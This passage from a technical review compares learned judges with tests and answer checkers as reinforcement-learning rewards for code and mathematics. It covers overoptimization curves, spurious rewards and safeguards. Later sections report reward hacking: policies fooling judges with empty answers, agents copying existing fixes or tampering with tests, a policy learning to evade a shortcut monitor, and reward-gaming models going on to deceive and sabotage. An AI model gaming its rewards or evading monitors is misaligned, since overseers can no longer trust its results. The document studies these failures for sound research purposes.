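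Dividing a final score among a rollout's tokens also keeps the total reward fixed and changes only how much credit each token gets. Bahrpeyma describes work by Chan and colleagues (2024) that does this. If the final score comes from a judge, however, the policy still learns to produce whatever that judge scores highly.

DeepSeek did not use a step-level reward model for R1. According to Roitman, DeepSeek reasoned that checkable answers already provide enough signal and that scoring the steps would give the policy something else to exploit.

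## What does a learned judge bring in besides correctness?

A learned judge brings in the knowledge already in its starting model, extra labelled rollouts, extra computation and preferences about style. The run trained on tests usually gets none of these. When training with the judge gives better results, these additions may be the cause, rather than the judge's graded scores or its ability to correct the tests' mistakes. None of the comparisons so far separates these causes.

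### What the judge-trained run receives

The table lists what several judges drew on that the matching run with tests or an answer checker did not.

| Judge | Outside knowledge | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| CodeScaler | General preference data, through Skywork's reward model | A complete 250-step run with tests, then training the judge |
| SWE-RM | Test results on rollouts by stronger agents | Over 400,000 agent rollouts, then training the judge |
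| HERO's reward model | The data behind an existing mathematics reward model | Scoring every rollout |
| TinyV | Verdicts of larger language models | Checking each rejected answer |
| Yao and colleagues' judge | Scoring criteria written by GPT-5.6 Sol | Earlier rollouts for each task |
| Wu, Zhao and colleagues' comparisons | The project's real fix | Comparing pairs of failed rollouts |
| Cao and He's critic | Only what the critic's own starting model knew | Writing a diagnosis of every program |

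Building the judge can take more work than the training run itself. Shum and colleagues trained their policy for about 100 steps, with a batch size of 64 and 16 rollouts per task. If the batch size counts tasks, that comes to about 100,000 rollouts. They collected about four times as many to build their judge, SWE-RM, then trained it on the usable ones for about 20 hours on four nodes of H100 chips.

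CodeScaler needed an earlier reinforcement learning run of 250 steps, which produced about 256,000 programs if it used the same batch size as the later runs (128 problems with eight programs each). The full procedure therefore took 500 steps, while the policy trained on tests got 250. A fairer comparison would be against a tests-only run of 500 steps, or a run that starts from a policy fine-tuned on the first run's passing programs.

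Reuse and fast scoring can offset some of the resources spent building the judge. One judge served all six of CodeScaler's comparisons with tests. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues measured 146 seconds to score eight programs for each of 467 problems, against 517 seconds to run eight generated tests on each program. But a developer who wants the best policy from a fixed budget has to count the resources used to build the judge, which the published tables don't include.

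### Can a score pass on knowledge?

A learned judge can pass knowledge from its training data to the policy, even though the policy receives only a number for each rollout. Suppose a judge has learned from working solutions to a problem that they all sort the input first. It can then give a higher score to a failing program that sorts than to one that doesn't, whereas tests would give both zero. The policy learns from these scores to sort the input before it has ever solved the problem.

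CodeScaler could have done this on DeepCoder's problems, because it had learned from about two pairs of programs for each of them.

General knowledge from Skywork's reward model cannot explain the win by itself, because training with that model alone gave much worse results than training with tests. That knowledge may still have been necessary. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues did not train a judge on the same pairs starting from a plain Qwen3 model, which would have shown how much the earlier preference training contributed. CodeScaler's lead also did not depend on the judge being more capable than the policy. CodeScaler learned from programs written by an 8B policy, yet its lead on DeepCoder was larger when it trained a 14B policy.

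With SWE-RM, the knowledge did come partly from stronger models. Qwen3-Coder-Max, one source of its rollouts, solves far more of SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt than the policy did after training. But the strength of the source mattered less than its variety. Shum and colleagues compared judges trained on different rollouts by how well they scored attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, a smaller model:

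| Rollouts used to train the judge | AUC | Calibration error | Tasks solved, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash's own | 0.785 | 0.148 | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4's | 0.778 | 0.113 | 58.2% |
| A mixture | 0.804 | 0.033 | 59.6% |

A judge trained only on Claude's rollouts ranked no better than one trained on Flash's own. This comparison measures the judge's accuracy, not what a policy learns from it, so the policy could still be learning something from the stronger agents through the judge. One way to check would be to fine-tune the policy directly on the stronger agents' successful rollouts. If that brought the same gain, the judge would be an indirect way of copying those agents.

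The best evidence that a judge can help without outside knowledge comes from the chat experiments by Razin and colleagues. They built each proxy reward model from the policy's own starting point, using only labels from the "ground truth" reward, and the best proxies still gave faster progress at first than the ground truth did. However, the proxies had the benefit of extra labels. The team trained them on 80% of the data and the policy on the rest, so the ground-truth run never benefited from the labels in that 80%.

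### Preferences for length and style

Reward models also respond to an answer's style. The benchmark RM-Bench measures this by pairing a good answer with a subtly flawed one and varying the style of both. The good answer is more detailed or better formatted in the easy pairs, the styles match in the normal pairs, and the flawed answer has the more attractive style in the hard pairs. A reward model that ignored style would score the same on all three. The figures below, from Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, give the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

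| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7B | 92.8 | 82.3 | 54.5 | 38.3 |
| CodeScaler, 1.7B | 91.7 | 83.2 | 61.5 | 30.2 |
| Skywork, 4B | 92.1 | 85.0 | 64.4 | 27.7 |
| CodeScaler, 4B | 92.9 | 86.5 | 69.2 | 23.7 |
| Skywork, 8B | 91.8 | 85.5 | 67.0 | 24.8 |
| CodeScaler, 8B | 92.5 | 87.9 | 71.8 | 20.7 |
| AceCoder, 7B | 79.9 | 74.4 | 62.2 | 17.7 |

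When style favoured the wrong answer, the smallest Skywork model did little better than guessing. Training on test results reduced the effect of style at every size, but most of the effect remained. The smallest of the three CodeScaler models was the most affected by style, and it was also the only one that clearly did worse than tests as a training reward. These averages cover chat, mathematics and safety as well as code, so they show a general tendency rather than how much style matters when comparing two programs.

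The same benchmark shows that a coding judge keeps preferences unrelated to code. After training on programs alone, the 8B CodeScaler scored 96.4 on safety questions, compared with 96.5 for the Skywork model it started from, and its chat score rose from 80.6 to 83.0. It is unclear whether the preferences it kept about helpful and harmless answers affect how it scores ordinary programs.

For code, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues examined CodeScaler's worst ranking errors. In 347 groups of rollouts, the program with the highest score failed its tests. These programs were 28% longer than top-ranked programs that passed, contained 37% more algorithmic keywords and came with 38% longer written reasoning. In 166 groups, the program with the lowest score passed. Those responses were about half as long as lowest-ranked ones that failed. The team concludes that CodeScaler partly rewards length and keywords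 instead of quality and scores concise solutions too low.

Differences in problem difficulty could produce both patterns even if length had no effect on the judge's scores. Hard problems need longer programs, and even the highest-ranked program is often wrong. On easy problems, nearly every program is short and correct, so the lowest-ranked one usually passes. The figure for written reasoning supports this explanation, because CodeScaler receives only the extracted code and so cannot have rewarded the reasoning. GRPO compares programs for the same problem, so a useful test would check whether the longer of two programs for one problem gets a higher score than its correctness warrants. The example with the black and white balls fits that description, since the wrong program had 661 characters and the correct one 278, but a single example cannot show a general bias.

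How much style can affect a judge's score also depends on the judge's input. Comments and variable names can affect CodeScaler's score, but text outside the code, such as an introduction or a confident closing remark, cannot. SWE-RM's input also includes the agent's remarks about its own progress, so it has more opportunity to reward an agent for sounding successful.

### Qualities that tests miss

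Some preferences beyond correctness are welcome. Two programs that pass every test earn the same reward from those tests, but developers will usually prefer the one that a colleague can read and change. A judge that reads the whole program, or the whole derivation in mathematics, could favour the better one, as Gorinski and colleagues hoped theirs would. Han and colleagues' checklists for software agents made such preferences explicit.

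There is little evidence on whether training with a judge improves these qualities. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, like Shum and colleagues, compare their trained policies by the share of problems solved. A policy's code could become much easier or harder to read without changing that share. HERO's reward model scores complete solutions, but the evaluation grades only the answers, so HERO's results do not show whether the reasoning became sounder.

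The only hint about code structure is unfavourable. Among the programs that CodeScaler scored lowest in their group, correct ones were 32% more likely than wrong ones to be divided into several functions, and 18% more likely to use recursion. Differences between problems could produce this pattern, but if CodeScaler undervalued these designs when comparing programs for the same problem, it would steer a policy away from modular code, which is usually easier to maintain.

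A developer who wants readable code could add a separate readability score with a known weight and measure its effect on the pass rate. This would be more transparent than relying on a correctness judge to favor readable code, because a general reward model combines preferences with unknown weights.

### Random rewards that raise scores

A policy can improve even when its reward contains no information about correctness. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Rewarding wrong answers raised accuracy by 24.6 points in the version of the results that Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote. The same rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

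Shao and colleagues argue that training amplified a behaviour the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code that it never runs, and the share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%. They attribute the change to GRPO's limit on how far each update can move a probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.8 can gain up to 0.16 in one update, while a token with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Random rewards raise the probability of common and rare behaviour equally often, but the limit lets common behaviour gain more.

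Much of the reported gain may come from measuring the starting model badly. Chandak and colleagues examined seven papers on reinforcement learning, this one included, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than standard evaluations do. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the dispute, gives the starting score as 49.4% in the paper and 64.3% in the corrected evaluation. The random-reward policy improved by only about 6.5 points from the higher starting score, and the policy with true rewards by about 14. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by Shao's team, reports that a meaningless prompt improved the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt.

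### Memorized answers or existing skill?

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen MATH-500, so they gave it only the first 60% of each problem. It reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems from May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release, the Qwen model reproduced none and answered 2% correctly.

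They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. True rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily, random rewards made training unstable without reliable improvement, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They conclude that spurious rewards had mainly helped it recall memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also investigates this hypothesis.

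In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO's limit affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved when they removed it. Random rewards also raised a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but training without the limit then became unstable and performance fell. A smaller Qwen2.5-Math model did not make comparable gains, although it too may have seen the test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the Llama model's base and teacher both show signs of having seen MATH-500, which weakens the Llama result as evidence against memorization.

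They propose that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. Suppose 14 of 16 rollouts are correct. With true rewards, each correct rollout earns 1 − 14/16 = 0.125 more than the group's mean, or 1.75 in total. Random rewards reduce this total to zero on average, a loss of 1.75. The loss is 4 if eight rollouts are correct, but it is 1.75 again if only two are, so a small loss does not distinguish strong models from weak ones. Random rewards also give zero average push toward correct answers in every case, so the calculation can explain why a strong model's training is steadier, but not why its accuracy rises.

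The latest experiments show that memorized test answers don't fully explain the gains from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved versions of OLMo-2-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems. One version came from early in mid-training, the late stage of pretraining that uses more task-focused data. Its accuracy started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, four of which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. A version from the end of the previous stage gained only 4.3 points from random rewards but 79.5 from true ones.

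In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced every training question with random tokens. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt still included the instruction to solve a math problem, but accuracy never exceeded 23% without it. The policy could not have learned arithmetic from random tokens, so training must have made it more reliable at using a skill it already had.

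The gains were erratic, though. Across twelve versions from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. This inconsistency may also explain why Wu, Zhang and colleagues found no reliable benefit on their own clean problems. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies use different prompts, limits and models. They also warn that almost any reward can look useful on benchmarks older than the model.

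### Do the comparisons isolate the reward?

Improvement over an untrained model is therefore poor evidence that a judge recognizes correct work. It is better evidence if a policy trained with the judge outperforms one trained on test results, because both start with the same hidden skills and memorized answers. The judge-trained policy could still do better because the judge brings those out faster.

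CodeScaler's results suggest that an arbitrary score would not have worked as well. Skywork's and AceCoder's reward models also gave the Qwen3 policies varied, graded scores, but both did worse than tests. In the most direct control, Wu, Zhao and colleagues added random scores to their agents' test results and found no benefit. CodeScaler and SWE-RM would be more convincing with the same control.

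Most of the winning policies are Qwen models, but HERO also worked with OctoThinker, which derives from Llama, and Cao and He's critic also helped DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. DeepSeek's early result involved no Qwen model. The evidence for replacing good tests altogether is narrower. CodeScaler's training experiments used only Qwen3 policies, and its results with other families come from best-of-N selection. When it chose among eight programs written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, it raised accuracy on CodeContests from 15.9% to 21.8%.

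The age of the benchmarks is also a concern because MBPP dates from 2021 and even the LiveCodeBench problems that Zhu, Zhou and colleagues used predate Qwen3. Averaged over the six comparisons, CodeScaler led by 2.5 points on MBPP and by 1.3 on LiveCodeBench, whose problems are newer. We would expect a larger lead on older problems if the judge helped the policy recall them, but the 2.7-point lead on Codeforces doesn't clearly fit that pattern, and the differences are small.

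Training settings can also favour one reward over another. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues penalized the policy for drifting from its reference model, with a weight of 0.005, because they found that this stabilized training with reward models. The published settings appear to apply the same penalty to the tests-only runs, where it could do more harm. When every program in a group gets the same test result, the penalty alone acts on the tests-only policy and pulls it back toward the reference model, whereas CodeScaler's scores still give its policy a training signal. Some recent methods omit the penalty, and a tests-only run without it would show whether it held the baseline back.

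Tuning raises the same problem. For example, HERO's main constant had no counterpart in the checker-only run. Cao and He, by contrast, gave their baseline twice as many rollouts, but their critic had to write a diagnosis of every program.

Luck may matter more than any of these. Mao and colleagues trained 16 copies of one model on the same stored rollouts with random rewards. The copies gained 4.5 points on average, but the best one gained 66.5. Rewards that carry real information should give far more consistent results, but this shows how misleading one run can be. CodeScaler and SWE-RM report a single score for each setting in their main comparisons. With 500 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the choice of tasks alone gives each SWE-bench Verified score a standard error of about 2.2 points. Because both policies attempt the same tasks, the difference between their scores is somewhat more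 precise, but it is still subject to variation between training runs.

Scoring the final policies with tests probably puts the judge at a disadvantage. The policy trained on tests has already been optimized for that kind of evaluation, and a judge-trained policy gets no credit for clearer code or for handling cases that the benchmark omits. It also cannot score higher through style alone, because its programs have to run correctly.

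### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Razin and colleagues' design is a good starting point because its judges had no outside knowledge and every reward had the same scale. A version for code would replace their "ground truth" reward model with real tests and add a judge with outside knowledge.

The researchers would split a set of programming problems in half. All policies would share a first training run on one half, with ordinary tests as the reward, and the judges would learn from the programs written during that run. Each policy would then continue from the same point on the other half with a different reward. The tests-only policy would therefore also benefit from the first run, and no judge could recall solutions to the problems it was scoring.

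Six rewards would be enough to separate the main explanations:

| Label | Reward on the second half |
|---|---|
| A | Ordinary tests, pass/fail |
| B | Much stronger tests, pass/fail |
| C | Judge built from the policy's starting model, with scores cut to pass/fail |
| D | The same judge, with graded scores |
| E | Judge built from a general reward model, with graded scores |
| F | Ordinary tests plus random scores |

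If B beat A, errors in the ordinary tests were holding the policy back, and the size of the lead would show how much correcting them improves the policy. If C also beat A, the judge had corrected enough of those errors to help. C's cutoff should accept the same share of programs as the ordinary tests do, so that the two differ only in which programs they accept.

D and C come from the same network, so any lead for D over C would measure the value of graded feedback. Any lead for E over D would measure imported knowledge, since both judges would learn from the same test results. F would show whether varied scores help even when they mean nothing. These effects may not add up, because graded scores may help only when the judge is accurate enough.

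Each reward should have its own drift penalty strength, tuned with the same amount of computation on problems kept out of the final evaluation. The tests-only policy should also get enough extra training steps to match the computation used to train and run the judges. Repeating the experiment with an OLMo model, whose developers publish its intermediate versions, would show whether the result depends on Qwen.

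The final evaluation would need problems written after the models' training data was collected, with large test suites that none of the rewards had used. Programmers could then compare pairs of programs for the same problem without knowing which policy wrote which. Comparing only correct programs would keep readability separate from correctness.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about five runs per reward would usually be enough to detect a true difference of 3 points. Detecting a difference of 1.5 points, roughly CodeScaler's lead with the 8B policy on DeepCoder, would take about 16 runs per reward, or 96 in all.

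## Which reward holds up under prolonged training?

Answer checkers and tests have a better record in long training runs than learned judges used alone. Policies can game both kinds of reward, though, and a developer is less likely to notice when a policy games the tests. The experiments in which a reward model matched or beat the tests were short, about 100 steps for SWE-RM and 250 for CodeScaler, so they give little evidence about longer runs.

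### Why an accurate judge can fail

Researchers usually measure a judge's accuracy on outputs that some policy has already written. Training then moves the policy towards outputs that the judge scores highly, including those it scores too highly. Suppose a policy's answers fall into three groups:

| Kind of answer | Share before training | Share the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 95% |
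| Wrong in an ordinary way | 59.9% | 5% |
| Wrong in an unusual way | 0.1% | 100% |

The judge gives the right verdict on 94.9% of these answers. But a policy that wrote only the unusual wrong answers would earn an average reward of 1, more than the 0.95 earned by a policy that always answered correctly.

This failure can take a long time to appear. In a simple model of learning, the share of each kind of answer grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. The ratio between two kinds then changes by a factor of

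e^(Δt)

where Δ is the difference between their rewards and t is the training time. For correct and ordinary wrong answers, Δ is 0.90, so correct answers outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1 when t is about 5.6. For unusual and correct answers, Δ is only 0.05, and the unusual ones don't catch up until t is about 120. A developer who stopped at 20 would see an almost perfect policy. A real policy might also never find the unusual answer, because training only reinforces outputs that the policy happens to sample.

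### The overoptimization curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of answers to general instructions, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. As they optimized a policy against each proxy, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern they call overoptimization.

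To measure how far the policy had moved, they used its KL divergence from the starting policy. This is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the outputs y that the trained policy writes, where π(y) is an output's probability after training and π₀(y) its probability before. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score follows

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-N selection

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

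The constant α describes how much optimization helps at first, and β describes how fast the harm grows. With best-of-N selection, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The team chose the best-of-N formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, then successfully tested it on selections from up to 60,000.

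Larger proxy reward models and more training data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but did not overoptimize more. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

The decline in the true score must come from errors in the proxy other than random noise, such as rewarding a feature even when it makes an answer worse. Gao and colleagues show that if a proxy's score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true score always rises with the proxy score, but by a smaller amount. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true score, the expected true score rises by 80% of the gain in the proxy score.

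The gold standard was itself a reward model, so the experiment shows one network diverging from another. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the fitted constants do not transfer directly to coding work. The shape of the curve applies more widely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in those methods. The effect of data is less settled, because the 2022 experiments varied the number of comparisons but did not produce an explicit law for its effect, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes.

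### A more accurate judge that did worse in training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied this problem in mathematics. They first compared three rule-based checkers with GPT-4o's verdicts, which agreed closely with those of human graders. When a checker accepted an answer, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time. But the checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and more when a stronger model had written them.

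The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. As in TinyV, a judge reviewed only the answers a rule-based checker had rejected. One run used a 1.5B DeepSeek model as the judge without further training, and another used a version the team had fine-tuned for judging. On rejected answers, fine-tuning raised the judge's precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. The table gives the average score on six mathematics benchmarks at each run's best point.

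| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 |
| Rule-based checker | 55.0 |
| Checker and original judge | 57.3 |
| Checker and fine-tuned judge | 55.6 |

Training with the more accurate judge produced the worse policy. After about 450 steps, the reward from the fine-tuned judge jumped, but GPT-4o's scores for the policy's answers did not improve, and by the end they had fallen steeply. The policy had learned to submit answers that contained no mathematics but that the fine-tuned judge accepted.

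To look for such weaknesses directly, Huang and colleagues gave judges 13 kinds of deliberately misleading answers to 471 problems. Of the six kinds they highlight, fine-tuning made their judge easier to fool with five and harder to fool with one. For the kind that fooled it most, the success rate rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. But even the original judge accepted more than 20% of the answers in four of the six kinds. The team suspects that their policy wasn't strong enough to find these weaknesses. If so, the successful run shows only that the judge was safe with that policy for that long.

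Judges that gave a verdict without writing out their reasoning were much harder to fool. The 3B-parameter judge xVerify accepted at most 1.1% of any of the six kinds of misleading answer. In training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. A 0.5B version was just as hard to fool, so size does not explain the difference. Written reasoning can give a misleading answer more opportunities to influence the verdict. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise concludes that better reasoning doesn't necessarily make a judge more robust.

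That result may apply only to comparing short answers with a reference. Sun and colleagues' policy learned to exploit a software-repair judge that also skipped the written reasoning. Deciding whether a patch works is harder, and a judge that cannot do it accurately is easy to exploit with or without written reasoning.

Learned judges are most worth the risk when rule-based checking works badly. On a set of science questions where the checker accepted only 47% of correct answers, adding the original judge improved the policy by 3.6 points. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that a strong learned judge mattered more in training when answers were harder to check by rule.

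### Policies game tests too

Unit tests are also an imperfect proxy, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out. In Zhang's short runs on small Python functions, training did not increase the share of passing programs that were wrong. Software agents have many more ways to pass without solving the task, because they can search files, change the testing code and sometimes access the internet.

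In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team found that 4.3% of rollouts retrieved an existing solution, even though the team had already removed later changes from the project histories and blocked network access for tasks that didn't need it. Of those rollouts, 72% passed the tests, compared with 60% of all rollouts. Rollouts that tried to tamper with the tests passed less often than average, probably because the team had blocked the easiest ways to do it.

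They then compared a policy trained on tests alone with one trained on tests and a monitor, which read the record of each rollout and penalized signs of a shortcut. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent examined recent rollouts, and the team added any recurring new shortcuts to the monitor's list. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed and the percentage that passed without the monitor flagging them.

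| Benchmark | Tests alone: passed | Tests alone: passed, no flag | With monitor: passed | With monitor: passed, no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8 | 36.5 | 65.7 | 65.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5 | 50.7 | 67.2 | 66.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0 | 33.4 | 50.4 | 50.3 |
| Average | 68.8 | 40.2 | 61.1 | 60.5 |

The policy trained on tests alone is 7.7 points ahead on pass rate, but the monitor flagged about two fifths of its passes. It is 20 points behind when those are excluded. Late in training, its unflagged passes fell sharply while its overall pass rate stayed high.

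These figures probably exaggerate the difference. A flag does not prove cheating, since an agent might look up a related fix and still write its own repair. The second policy also learned to avoid this monitor, so its low flag rate may partly reflect shortcuts the monitor could not detect.

Longer training seems to make reward hacking worse. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes many new forms that appeared in the later stages of reinforcement learning. The team improved its system for blocking them and confirmed by reading rollouts that the known behaviour had stopped.

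The effects may also extend beyond the training tasks. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that learn to trick their rewards in programming environments can go on to deceive and sabotage in other situations (The Decoder, *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*). In a later experiment, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a model trained to game its rewards took part in simulated versions of real cyberattacks, which it had never done before that training. Standard behavioural tests of alignment barely revealed the change.

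### Which failure would a developer notice?

A developer who trains with a judge but evaluates with tests or an answer checker can usually tell when the judge fails, because the reward rises while the evaluation score falls. The outputs often change in obvious ways too. The policy that exploited Sun and colleagues' judge produced very short rollouts, and the one trained with Skywork's reward model in the CodeScaler experiments produced extremely long ones. Similarly, when the Qwen team trained a policy to build web pages, judges that scored the code and screenshots encouraged ever longer code. Training with a judge that scored the page as a program clicked through it led to better test scores and stable code length.

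Gaming of tests is harder to notice because developers often use tests for both training and evaluation, so a shortcut raises both the reward and the evaluation score. Hidden tests would catch a policy that fits its code to the visible tests, but not one that copies the real fix. A copied fix is correct and should pass any fair test, even though the policy has not learned to write it. Developers can detect this copying only by examining how the policy reached its answer.

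### Why DeepSeek went back to rules

In January 2025, seven months after DeepSeek-Coder-V2, DeepSeek rejected neural reward models for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes rewards from answer checkers for mathematics and from test suites for competition programming. DeepSeek's stated reasons are that reward models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes a lot of computation and complicates the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which summarizes what appears to be an earlier edition of the DeepSeek paper, adds that step-level reward models failed partly because it was hard to define a step or judge whether it was correct.

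The scale of training may account for the change of mind. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version without initial fine-tuning, for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts in each, or about 5.3 million in all. That is roughly 20 times as many as in a CodeScaler run. Over this period, its accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so the rule-based reward remained useful for far longer than anyone has tested CodeScaler. (The paper gives the accuracy and format rewards equal weight, which contradicts the weight of 0.1 that Roitman reports for the format bonus.)

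DeepSeek's published evidence of reward hacking is less direct. A policy's reward rose while its performance on Codeforces problems fell, but the reward came from a model trained to recognize helpful answers, not correct programs. This supports DeepSeek's caution about learned rewards without showing that a reward model that judged correctness would have failed. DeepSeek still used reward models for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

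### A judge trained alongside the policy

Proofs in ordinary mathematical language have no final answer to check, so DeepSeek returned to a learned judge for them in November 2025. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts score machine-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (seriously flawed). They then trained a judge to list each proof's problems and predict its score.

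At first, the judge could earn full reward by predicting the right score while inventing the problems it listed. The team trained a second model to check whether those problems were real and justified the score. After they added its verdict to the judge's reward, the average quality of the criticisms, as measured by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and score predictions stayed just as accurate.

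The policy writes a proof and then assesses it. If both outputs have the right format, its reward is

R = 0.76s + 0.24m(1 − |s′ − s|)

where s is the judge's score for the proof, s′ is the policy's own score, and m measures the quality of its self-criticism. If the judge gives the proof 0, a policy that claims a perfect proof earns nothing, while one that identifies the real flaws earns 0.24. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

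As the policy improved, it wrote proofs that were harder to judge, and the team used those proofs to retrain the judge. For each proof, they collected many criticisms, had the second model check them, and labelled the proof with the lowest score that enough valid criticisms supported. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Human experts graded the final proofs, which makes these results more convincing than the judge's own scores would be. They show that a learned judge can support strong training when a team keeps retraining it, which DeepSeek had avoided doing with R1. There was no rule-based reward to compare the judge with.

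### What developers reported using in 2026

Leading developers of open-weight models mostly still use rules and tests where they can. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps them for easily checked tasks and drops reward models that output only a number. For other tasks, the policy itself judges answers against written criteria, and DeepSeek trains it to judge and to answer at the same time. The judge therefore improves along with the policy, but the two may share blind spots.

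Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) combines several kinds of reward for general requests, because rule-based rewards are precise but cover only what a programmer can express as a rule. *AgentOmnia* (2026) uses rules and written criteria for agent tasks, with a language model as a backup if a rule-based check fails to run. Its developers warn that accuracy alone is not enough for choosing a reward model for training.

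| Source | Task | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Easily checked | Rules or tests |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Hard to check | The policy, acting as a judge |
| *GLM-5* | General requests | Rules, reward models and language-model judges |
| *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* | Software repair | Task completion, with shortcuts blocked |
| *The Verification Horizon* | Software repair | Tests and a monitor |
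| *The Verification Horizon* | Web pages | A judge of the page in use |
| *AgentOmnia* | Agent tasks | Rules, written criteria or both |

None of these descriptions includes a CodeScaler-style reward model used in place of good tests. The reason may be experience with reward hacking, or it may be that a gain of one to four points does not justify the extra work.

### How well do the safeguards work?

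One safeguard is to give the judge's bonus only to outputs that pass a check. *What Broke & Why* describes a case without this condition, in a task outside code and mathematics. The reward was a sum in which correctness was one of several terms, and the policy learned to earn points from the others. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while the training score stayed near 0.50.

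With this condition, the reward is

R = c(1 + bs)

where c is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, s is the judge's score from 0 to 1, and b is the largest bonus. If p* is the highest pass rate any policy can reach, the policy with the highest average reward must have a pass rate of at least

p* / (1 + b)

With b at 0.1, adding the judge's bonus only when a rollout passes keeps at least 91% of the best possible pass rate. When every rollout fails, all the rewards are zero, so the judge cannot steer GRPO on the hardest problems as it can with an unconditional bonus. The judge can still mislead GRPO on easy problems. Suppose one method always passes, another passes 95% of the time, and the judge slightly prefers the second. If GRPO samples four rollouts of each, all eight pass in 81% of groups. In those groups, GRPO turns the judge's slight preference into a full-sized update towards the less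 reliable method. Requiring a pass also doesn't stop a policy from gaming the check itself.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty, the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, did not improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given divergence. The penalty therefore worked much like stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. DeepSeek used a KL penalty for R1-Zero but replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without limiting its total. Even a small drift can do harm. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's accuracy on 84 questions fell from 50% to 33% between training steps 15 and 45, while the KL divergence was only about 0.007. That figure may be an average per token, so it isn't directly comparable with those of Gao and colleagues.

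Retraining the judge addresses the cause more directly, because the judge learns from the policy's current outputs. Cao and He retrain their critic after every batch, using fresh test results. The judge then gets better at predicting test results, but if the policy has learned to game the tests, the new labels also train the judge to reward that. DeepSeek's proof judge similarly depended on the model that checked its criticisms.

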